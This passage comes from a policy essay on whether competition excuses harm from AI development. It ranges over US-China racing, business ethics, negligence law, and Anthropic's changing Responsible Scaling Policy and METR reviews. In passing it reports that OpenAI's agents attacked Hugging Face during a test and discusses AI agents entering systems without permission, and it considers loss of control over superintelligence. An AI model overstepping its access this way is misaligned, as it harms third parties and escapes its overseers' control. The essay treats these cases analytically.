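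Anthropic wants to lengthen the lead by closing gaps in the chip controls and preventing distillation. It says the United States and its allies could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, according to gu-log (2026). The company's paper cites an estimate that Huawei would have only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. If these measures work, they are less harmful than racing, because they put the United States further ahead without making American models more dangerous.

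Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country with a two-year lead might spend six months of it on safety. At the same ratio, a seven-month lead would allow about seven and a half weeks. The developer in the opening example needs only six weeks to finish its safeguards, so competition with China can't justify that early release, even by Amodei's reasoning. If the rival six weeks behind is another American company, the developer would lose its lead by waiting, but the American lead would stay more or less intact.

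Five such delays of six weeks each would use up the whole seven-month lead if China kept going at full speed. ChinaTalk's article argues that China would slow down, because its companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of fresh material, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. The article acknowledges caveats, and much depends on how far Chinese companies could replace American models as a source.

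The current lead is too short for a longer slowdown. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and the AI Futures Project thinks many years are necessary. Amodei hopes to gain time by extending the lead and by coordinating with other companies and governments. Lifland objects that Amodei's second essay relies too little on an agreement with China, which the AI Futures Project thinks is probably necessary.

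Few people who argue for keeping a lead in AI say how long it would have to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that she asked people in Washington how far ahead is far enough, and none seemed to have a clear answer. She argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this does not make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Without a stated target, any lead can seem too short, so people can always argue for getting further ahead before slowing down.

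### When racing defeats its purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that if both are true, a race would be extremely dangerous, even for the country most likely to win.

The race could cause a war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the data centres before the superintelligence was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only in three cases. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. It might keep the project secret, but this is unlikely for such an enormous project. Or its rivals might think they could win, which would mean that the United States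 might lose.

The winner would then have to control what it had built. Slow improvement in AI would give other countries time to catch up, so only very rapid improvement could bring a decisive advantage. But control is hardest to maintain when capabilities grow very rapidly, and competition leaves less time to prepare. Even a modest lead in weapons or hacking is worth having, but losing a modest lead would be much less terrible than losing a decisive one, so it would justify much less risk.

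Finally, a controlled superintelligence would give the few people who directed it enormous power in their own country. Katzke and Futerman doubt that democratic checks would survive, especially if those people had built it quickly and in secret. If they are right, the argument for an American victory is weaker, because it depends on the United States remaining a democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, so an agreement could work if each side could verify that the other was complying. In 2024 they were optimistic about verification because they expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That now seems doubtful, since commercial models such as Claude already do much of the programming for their successors.

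Rendall and colleagues add that uncertainty makes war more likely. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments may both expect to win. They also note that some analysts think countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. But a government that wrongly feared a first strike could still be quick to attack in a crisis.

The AI Futures Project proposes a plan that fits the third condition better than racing does. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* answers the common objection that such coordination is too difficult.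 It argues that the alternative is to design acceptably safe versions of machines that could take over the world, and to do so before anyone else builds dangerous ones, and that it is far from obvious that this is easier.

Critics on the other side think even Amodei's milder plan concedes too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's view that everything depends on who wins. That would be a good reason to worry about a long pause by the United States alone, but it is a poor reason to refuse negotiations, which would reduce its lead only slightly.

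### People in countries that are not racing

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. They would share the dangers of a race between the two, and possibly the benefits, but have no vote in either country. They may also disagree with Americans about what is at stake.

Suppose someone values a democratic victory at 100 and a loss of control over AI at 0. If the democracy races, control is lost 20 per cent of the time, and the democracy wins in 80 per cent of the remaining cases. If it slows down, the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, but the democracy wins in only 60 per cent of the remaining cases. These figures are invented. The next table compares the two policies for people who take different views of an authoritarian victory.

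| Value of an authoritarian victory | Expected value of racing | Expected value of slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| 50 | 72 | 72 |
| 80 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

An American who would find a Chinese victory terrible has reason to favour the race. Someone in a third country who expects to have little influence under either winner may value a Chinese victory at 80, in which case the race is not worth the risk to her. If racing raised the chance of losing control to 30 per cent, it would be worthwhile only for people who valued an authoritarian victory at less than about 9. Someone who thinks a permanent world dictatorship would be worse than extinction would still favour racing.

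People in third countries might have good reasons to prefer that America win. A democracy has courts, a free press and elections that can remove a leader who abuses AI, and some of these protect foreigners a little. But American voters have little incentive to protect people abroad, and the stated aims can sound threatening to them. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's earlier call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A country with no nuclear weapons and no AI industry would have to rely on the winner's goodwill.

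The farmer in the firebreak example is owed an explanation and payment, and people in third countries can claim at least as much. A company or country that races in their name should be able to explain why its victory would be better for them, and not only for people at home. Since they bear part of the risk, it should guarantee them a share of the benefits, such as access to new medicines. They also need some assurance, before the race ends, about how the winner would use its power, because nobody could make the winner keep a promise afterwards.

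## How do business ethics and law treat harm done under competitive pressure?

Companies used competition to excuse their harmful conduct long before AI development, and philosophers and judges have long considered that excuse. Philosophers have mostly asked whether a firm may do things in the market that would be wrong elsewhere, while courts have had to decide whom to punish and who must pay.

### Is business a game?

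In 1968 Albert Carr argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that business has "game ethics", which differ from the ethics of religion. He compared bluffing in business to bluffing in poker, which does not reflect badly on the player's morals. *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* quotes him as writing that nobody expects people to play poker by the principles "preached in churches".

Part of Carr's case is the factual claim that firms need such practices to survive or succeed. The course outline *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”* points out that surviving and succeeding are very different.

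Comparing business to poker works best for dealings between competitors. A poker player chooses to play, knows that the others will bluff and can lose only what he bets. An AI developer that misleads a rival about its launch date may be treating it as one player treats another. But a hospital whose computers an attacker shuts down using the developer's model never chose to play, and the rules of poker don't let players take money from people outside the game.

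Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, rejects the idea that a professional role can make harming people permissible. He imagines a country called Badland, where everyone pursues his own advantage and one man dumps toxic waste near another's backyard. In neighbouring Roland, people do one another the same harm, but each acts as a trustee for someone else and takes pride in doing his duty. The victims are no better off. An executive who says he owes an early release to his shareholders is reasoning like a citizen of Roland. If the shareholders have no right to endanger a hospital, they can't give the executive that right by hiring him.

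Applbaum also lists pairs of claims that people easily confuse. The first claim in each pair may be true but justifies little. The second is false, though it would justify a lot if it were true. His example is a campaign strategist who slanders an opponent. The table applies three of the pairs to an early release.

| Justifies little, even if true | Would justify much more |
|---|---|
| Hospitals expect attacks. | Hospitals have consented to the risk of attacks. |
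| The release does more good than harm. | The release leaves nobody worse off overall. |
| If we don't release, a rival will. | If we don't release, a rival will do something worse. |

The first two claims on the right are false for most AI risks. The third is the "better us than them" argument, which a developer would have to support with evidence about its rivals.

Applbaum concedes that if only the sum of benefits and burdens matters, there is no deep objection to a harmful role in a system whose benefits at least equal its burdens. But he, like Scanlon, is a contractualist, so he does not think good consequences alone can justify such a role. He also allows that fair play can sometimes permit harsh tactics against people who willingly benefit from the same system. For example, a developer that profits from open competition has little ground to complain when a rival undersells it.

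### Why society allows competition

In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath defends competition by appealing to its purpose. If every runner trains for three hours a day, a slower runner can gain by training for four. The faster runners then have to do the same, and the same people win after much more effort. The runners might prefer an agreement to train less, but spectators get better races. Steroids set off the same escalation, but they damage the athletes' health, so sports authorities ban them.

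Markets work in a similar way. Sellers who undercut one another lose profits, but buyers get cheaper goods, and the resulting prices show how scarce things are. Heath therefore thinks competition exempts firms from some everyday moral rules. For example, a petrol station owner can cut his prices without asking how he would like it if the station across the street did the same.

The exemption exists for the public's benefit, so it doesn't cover ways of competing that destroy that benefit. In 1994, after Hungary privatised its food production, doctors traced an outbreak of lead poisoning to paprika. Manufacturers had been adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the spice's colour. Other firms copied the practice to keep up, until officials had to take all the paprika in the country off the shelves.

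Under Heath's market failures approach, firms should not profit from the ways in which real markets fall short of ideal ones, so they should not exploit externalities, their customers' ignorance or their own market power. A firm that makes outsiders pay part of its costs hasn't found a cheaper way to produce anything, and it puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Under these rules, a developer may cut its prices, build a better model or hire away a rival's researchers, but it may not save six weeks by leaving safeguards unfinished and making hospitals bear the cost.

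Heath adds that firms should not oppose rules meant to correct a market failure, as American carmakers did when they lobbied against mandatory seat belts. An AI developer that blames competition for its haste can often support a rule that would slow its rivals too.

### The firm that would fail alone

The hardest case for Heath is a firm that cannot afford to behave well unless its rivals do. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes describes a widget market in which buyers care only about price and complying with a certain law costs more than any firm's profit margin. One large firm starts breaking the law and cuts its price, and nobody can make it stop. The others must break the law too or sell at a loss, which few can do for long.

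Heath admits that a firm that was alone in following his rules "would be quickly eliminated from the marketplace" (quoted in Endörfer and Larue, *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, 2022). But he holds that the firm is still obliged to follow them. In his view, a rival's misconduct can at best excuse the firm for doing the same, but never justify it.

In *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, Silver and Garofalo describe one of Heath's examples, the American pulp and paper industry. In about 2009, a loophole rewarded firms for burning more fossil fuel, and they did so to avoid bankruptcy, although it clearly harmed the environment. Heath would excuse such firms. Silver and Garofalo note that Green thinks agents in this position are justified.

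Silver and Garofalo accept that competitive pressure could excuse harm, but they limit this excuse severely. They start from Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which no common authority protects people from one another, and argue that a firm would be excused if doing its duty threatened its vital interests. Most individuals inside the firm can't use this excuse. The firm can use it only if a company is enough like a person to have vital interests of its own, which many people doubt.

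Some arguments in business ethics treat a competitive disadvantage as enough of a threat to justify harm. That seems a low bar for frontier developers, which can fall behind for a few months and still raise billions of dollars. Managers may also misjudge the danger of falling behind. Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, told an Irish parliamentary inquiry that if the bank had stopped lending during the property boom, its competitors would have taken its customers within a week. But he admitted that stopping would have damaged the bank less than the crash did.

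Hughes, by contrast, argues that even when its rivals break the law, a business must obey laws that define who may use which physical or financial resources, even if obeying them makes it fail. Every business relies on others to respect its property, so it can't consistently make an exception for itself whenever competition is tight. But fairness or self-preservation may sometimes justify breaking other kinds of laws.

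A law against breaking into other people's computers seems to belong to the first kind, so a developer could not let its agents use a stranger's server to keep up with a rival. A rule requiring safety tests before release may belong to the second, although it could protect far more people. Hughes's distinction is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a violation would do.

Other critics doubt that Heath's rules give firms usable advice. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, points out that real markets never meet all the conditions of perfect competition, and that meeting as many as possible does not necessarily give the most efficient result. For example, if a careful developer follows the rules and loses customers to a careless one, outsiders may end up worse off. Endörfer and Larue add that a factory owner can't know how much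 pollution would be best for everyone, because the owner lacks information about other people's costs and preferences.

They also think Heath permits too much. In their example, Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. The market has worked perfectly, so nobody has broken Heath's rules. A translator who loses her clients to a chatbot is in a similar position.

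Endörfer and Larue would forbid firms to exploit a market failure only when the firms can foresee that it will put severe and unjustifiable burdens on third parties. A developer can follow this rule without calculating the ideal level of risk, because it can tell that a model able to shut down hospitals is dangerous enough for the rule to apply. The rule protects the translator less, since economists don't normally count a fall in the price of someone's work as a market failure.

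Heath says that "we accept" the moral compromises of the market in return for its efficiency. Pouryousefi (2023), in *Ethics for Capitalists*, replies that Heath offers little evidence that people widely agree to this, and that he needs to say more about whose voices count. Accepting that shops compete on price does not commit a patient to accepting that AI companies may compete on how fast they complete safety tests.

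### What counts as reasonable care

In most lawsuits over accidental harm, the victim has to show negligence. This means that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her harm. The American judge Learned Hand put the second part into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

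*B* < *P* × *L*

If a precaution only reduces the risk, the right side is the expected loss that the precaution prevents. In the opening example, six weeks of work prevents an average of 1.5 hospital shutdowns. If each shutdown costs $10 million, the work prevents $15 million of expected losses. If the work and the inconvenience to customers together cost $10 million, the early release is negligent.

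Suppose the developer would also lose $90 million in profits to its rival by waiting. If those profits count as part of the burden, waiting costs $100 million and the early release looks reasonable. But an economist would leave them out, because the rival would earn the $90 million and society would not lose it. Competition would then make no difference to the result. Judges and juries seldom do this calculation explicitly, so it is hard to predict how they would treat a lost lead.

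A developer might also argue that it was as careful as everyone else in the industry. Hand dealt with this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges north from Virginia when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, although receivers were cheap. Other tugs in the area had heard weather warnings by radio and taken shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owners liable. Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must finally decide what care requires.

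He also noted that some tug companies had thought radios necessary, and said that the court could at least find that these companies were right and the others too slack. So a developer has a weak defence if it points to careless rivals, and the practices of a more careful rival can be strong evidence against it. If Anthropic delays a model to improve its safeguards, a lawyer can ask why another company with a similar model did not. In this way the law can spread good practices to companies that do not want to copy them. Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, and jurors may hesitate to find that every company in an industry was negligent.

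Evidence of a race can even increase what a company has to pay. Ford developed the Pinto in a hurry to compete with small imported cars. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a 13-year-old passenger who was badly burned when a Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The jury could conclude from the evidence that managers knew the fuel tank was vulnerable and rejected inexpensive improvements to save money. If the family's lawyers in the Raine case prove their claim that OpenAI cut its safety testing to beat Google, they could use it in the same way.

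Courts are also unsympathetic to the claim that someone else would have done the same damage. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), a fire started by a locomotive merged with a second fire and destroyed a man's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss. A developer whose rival only planned a similar release has a weaker argument than the railway, because only the developer's release caused harm.

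### Why economic pressure rarely excuses a crime

Criminal law recognises duress and necessity as defences, but neither fits ordinary competition. The Model Penal Code, an American model statute that many states have drawn on, limits duress to threats of unlawful force against a person, so a threat to someone's income does not qualify. A defendant who recklessly put himself in a position where duress was likely also loses the defence. Even if commercial threats counted, a company that joined a race knowing the pressure it would face might lose the defence for this reason.

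The legal defense of necessity is a version of the lesser-evil justification. Its most famous test was *R v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a dying cabin boy. They would probably have died otherwise, but an English court found them guilty of murder. The judges asked who should decide whether such a killing was necessary, since the men who made the decision had benefited from it. The Crown later reduced their death sentences to six months in prison.

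Modern American law is somewhat more lenient. A defendant usually has to show that the danger was imminent, that he had no lawful alternative and that he prevented a greater harm than he caused. A developer that broke the law to stop a rival from causing an AI catastrophe would struggle to meet the first two conditions, because it would be relying on a forecast and could have gone to the government instead.

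Courts have generally rejected economic need as a defence, even when the defendants were hungry. During the Depression, a group of unemployed people in Anacortes, Washington, asked the Red Cross for more flour, were refused, and took groceries from a shop. The state's highest court upheld convictions in *State v. Moe* (1933) and said that economic necessity had never been a defence to a criminal charge. A company that fears for its market share has a much weaker case, because it can borrow, sell a division or close without its owners going hungry. Some firm is always close to failure in a market economy, so this defence would be available for almost any business crime.

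In contract law, "economic duress" only lets someone escape an agreement that the other side obtained by an improper threat. It does not permit them to harm a third party.

### AI developers in court

Courts have begun to apply these ideas to AI, mostly in cases about chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with one of the company's chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

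If other judges follow this approach, victims can argue both that the company was negligent and that the design was defective. In many states they would then try to show that a safer design was feasible, and a rival's product may be the best proof.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Where California law applies, OpenAI therefore cannot answer a claim over the Hugging Face attack by saying that its agents decided on it themselves. It can still argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that something else caused the loss.

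Another California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. Developers still largely decide how safe a model must be, but a company that materially weakens its framework has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that lowered its safeguards because a rival had done so would have to defend that decision in public.

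The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. Only individuals can claim under it, so a patient injured when an attack shut down a hospital might be able to use it, but the hospital could not use it to recover its own losses.

In the cases against OpenAI, no court has yet decided whether the company took reasonable care. A judge may first have to decide whether a developer owes any duty to a stranger such as Suzanne Adams, who never used ChatGPT. When an attacker misuses a model, the developer will argue that the crime, not the model's release, caused the harm. Courts often reject this argument if the crime was foreseeable, and a developer whose own testers had warned of it would struggle to show that it was unforeseeable. It is also unclear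 whether a general-purpose model counts as a product when other companies build their own apps on it, and how much testing a reasonable developer would do.

Displaced translators would probably have no claim even if courts decided all these questions against the developers, because negligence law generally doesn't compensate people who have lost only income, without injury or property damage.

### Permission to act and the duty to pay

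In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm began. The captain could not leave safely, so he kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 in damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's supreme court found that he had acted prudently. But the ship's owner still had to pay for the repairs, because the captain had saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. The court compared him to a starving man who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it when he can.

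Two judges dissented. They thought the damage was an unavoidable accident and that a dock owner who does business with ships accepts such risks. A developer could not make the second argument to a hospital it has no dealings with.

The majority's reasoning separates the question of whether the developer was permitted to release the model from the question of who should bear the resulting losses. People arguing about AI often treat these as one question. Suppose an early release earns the developer $90 million and adds $15 million to hospitals' expected losses. The developer could pay for those losses and keep $75 million. Having to pay would also give it less reason to release early.

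Payment cannot remedy every harm. Money could fully repair the dock that the captain damaged, but it cannot bring back a patient who died during a shutdown, and *Dudley and Stephens* suggests that some harms remain forbidden however great the need. When money can repair the harm, a developer still owes the hospital for the damage, even if it proves that it was right to release early.

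## What should a developer do when its rivals will not hold back?

Suppose the developer in the opening example learns that its rival will release in six weeks whatever happens. The developer can't change that, but it still decides what its agents may access or change, what its testers must find out before a release, whom it tells when something goes wrong, and who checks its judgement. If the critics are right that fear of a rival doesn't justify harm, the developer has duties in each of these decisions even if no other company accepts them.

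### Limits without an exception for rivals

Most of the harms in this dispute add up, so a second unguarded model increases the risk to a hospital even when another is already on sale. A developer should therefore set some limits that hold whatever its rivals do. For example, it would not let its agents enter a computer system without the owner's permission, and it would test hacking abilities only on machines cut off from the internet. If its own testers could use a model to harm third parties, it would not release the model until it had fixed the problem.

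Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a limit that applies regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against people who want a model's help with chemical or biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep even this promise.

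The main objection to a fixed limit is that it can leave outsiders worse off by driving customers to a careless rival. This objection is serious when a limit delays a developer by years, but the limits above require only some isolated machines and a few weeks of work. A developer that wants an exception should have to show that breaking the limit would protect people from substantially worse harm. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy came close to this standard by allowing weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent.

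### When a promise may depend on rivals

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back only if rivals do the same. Such a promise can be reasonable when it concerns the pace of development, because one company's delay gives the world little extra time. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay gave the world only two or three extra days. If every frontier developer waited, the world would gain much more time. The promise also gives rivals the assurance they need in a stag hunt.

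Protecting a hospital is different. In the opening example, six weeks of work cuts the expected number of shutdowns caused through the developer's model from 2 to 0.5. Suppose another 2 are expected through the rival's model, and the same work would cut these to 0.5 as well.

| Who does the work | Expected shutdowns |
|---|---|
| neither | 4 |
| only the developer | 2.5 |
| both | 1 |

The developer's work prevents an estimated 1.5 hospital shutdowns whether or not the rival does the same. If the developer does the work only if the rival does, it leaves hospitals exposed because of a decision they don't control. The developer could lower its estimate if attackers who couldn't use its model would use the rival's to shut down the same hospitals. But it would need evidence of what those attackers would do, and the rival's release date alone is not enough.

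Harm to identifiable people, in this sense, is harm that someone could trace to particular victims. The developer need not know their names beforehand.

The risk of extinction comes partly from a developer's own model and partly from the pace of the whole field. If a developer thinks its next model carries an independent 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, it can remove that risk by not building the model, whatever its rivals do. A promise to hold back if rivals do is therefore reasonable only for the risk that comes from the field's pace. To run the risk from its own model, the developer needs a lesser-evil justification, with evidence that holding back would be substantially worse.

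### Evidence before exposure

A developer should find out how dangerous a model is before exposing people outside the company to its risks, because they can't inspect an unreleased model or refuse the risk. It should do this before risky tests and internal use as well as before release, since these can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Amodei now wants the law to require risk assessments before each new training run and before internal use, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

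Anthropic's policy recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it does not commit Anthropic to meeting this standard if others don't. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The reports let outsiders examine Anthropic's reasons, but they don't set a level of risk at which it must hold back.

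A developer that had to prove its models safe before release might never release anything, because the evidence can be impossible to get. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

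But a developer can act on uncertain evidence without stopping. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it turned on stronger protections without proof that its model needed them. A developer can also release a model to a few trusted users first and demand better evidence as the possible harm grows. In the opening example the evidence is clear anyway, because the testers have found the fault and know how to fix most of it.

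### Telling and paying the people harmed

Someone who doesn't know that an agent has been inside her system can't look for damage or fix the security gap. The developer should contact her within days, give her its records of what happened, and pay for clear losses without waiting for a lawsuit. The *Vincent* case supports payment even when the developer acted prudently.

Competition is an especially poor excuse for a delay like OpenAI's 83 days after the Medicare breach, because an email costs almost nothing.

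Amodei accepts part of the duty to compensate victims. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that developers should be liable when their carelessness causes harm, and that obeying an AI law should not shield them from such claims. Under this rule, a victim would get no compensation if the developer had been careful.

The victim needs the warning whatever the company's rivals do. A company that discloses a failure risks lawsuits and bad press, while a rival that keeps quiet about the same failure avoids both, which is a good reason to make every company disclose. The company may also want to establish the facts first, as OpenAI did, but it can tell the victim what it knows and add the rest later.

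### Reviewers without a stake

A company that judges its own risks has a conflict of interest, so people with no stake in the company should check its judgement. They need access to unreleased models and internal records, freedom to publish, and an income that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

Anthropic's policy sets sensible criteria for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. They must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships there, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue and reputation. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 the trust meant to protect the company's mission has had the power to approve its choice and to request a review.

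METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

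Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admits that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that publishing the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That is a fair objection to publishing everything, but Anthropic could still show the evidence to a second reviewer in confidence. It has already shared such material with METR, whose *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

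METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that disliked its findings could withdraw both. METR did publish an awkward finding of faster progress while Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown, although investors may have welcomed the news.

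The embedded evaluators are a separate arrangement, and Amodei says they have begun work. They will be more convincing once they publish something that costs Anthropic money or forces it to change its plans.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

A company is least likely to judge fairly whether to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. It should therefore say in advance what would make it stop, who will decide whether that has happened, and what it will do then.

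In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities got ahead of its safety procedures. Anthropic widened the policy's exception for cases where rivals were careless in October 2024. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge was that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely, so it acted on a forecast. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

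Anthropic also had practical reasons. Governments had acted slowly, the company had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and it thought a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Karnofsky, who says he led the development of the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leaders thought models might well cross the next important thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models' weights from state-backed attackers by then without a pause, possibly of years, or something with a similar effect. He also thinks the old policy distorted risk assessment, because staff who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very burdensome requirements.

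Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early policies of this kind to the first version of a product, which a company tries out and improves. This approach is sensible for a testing method but suits a promise to stop less well, because such a promise is useful only if the company keeps it even when it would rather revise it.

Many people had taken the pledge as firm. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. Another commenter says people made career decisions relying on it. Karnofsky replies that there is probably some truth in such claims, but that he has seen few specifics about who promised what. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change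 openly, but thinks the company broke promises that others relied on and made future cooperation harder.

Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They then compared three options: keeping the pledge and falling behind, keeping it and using the exception, or dropping it openly and publishing more about the risks. They prefer the last, though they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic could also have kept a narrower pledge, promising to pause whenever it lacked safeguards it could build by itself and making only the rest of the pledge conditional on help from governments or rivals.

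Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delays in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors close to matching that model have strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic will match those measures. Neither covers a close race with a careless rival, when outsiders most need protection. The policy also says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The board and the trust must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

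One threshold in Version 3.4 is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, provided that the automation of research plausibly explains much of it and further acceleration seems likely. METR's best estimate, made soon afterward from benchmark scores, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Crossing it mainly requires extra security work and, if the company redacts its Risk Report heavily, an outside review, but does not by itself require Anthropic to stop.

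Ambiguous thresholds are a real difficulty for Anthropic, but a company can decide in advance which way to err. For example, it could promise to stop larger training runs for three months if reviewers can't rule out that it has crossed a threshold, and to publish the reviewers' advice before it resumes. It would sometimes stop unnecessarily, but the time limit would cap how much it lost.

### The restraint of 2026

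Anthropic and OpenAI both held back in 2026, although neither had a binding duty to. The table shows what the company gave up with each step and what outsiders could check.

| Restraint | Cost to the company | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June | part of a lead of several months | whether the model was on general sale |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | a "real competitive cost", in its own words | very little beyond its own account |
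| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | revenue from the model | whether it was on sale, but not whether staff used it |
| Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators | some secrecy and control | whatever the evaluators publish |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | time, and the work of engineers it moved to safety | a statement to investors, but not the original schedule |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before a new frontier model helps build the next | two weeks of faster research | nothing, unless an evaluator reports on it |

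The account of OpenAI's September pause comes from NDTV Profit (2026). The figures for Mythos come from Amodei, as quoted on the blog Tech Trenches. He wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk" of its lead. Tech Trenches also reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. If so, holding back a model protects outsiders only as well as the company can keep it secure.

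Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. There is some evidence for the delay, however. On 26 October, a month before Amodei's essay, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it had decided to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so investors had better assurance about the delay than the people it was meant to protect. Because of that risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule did change.

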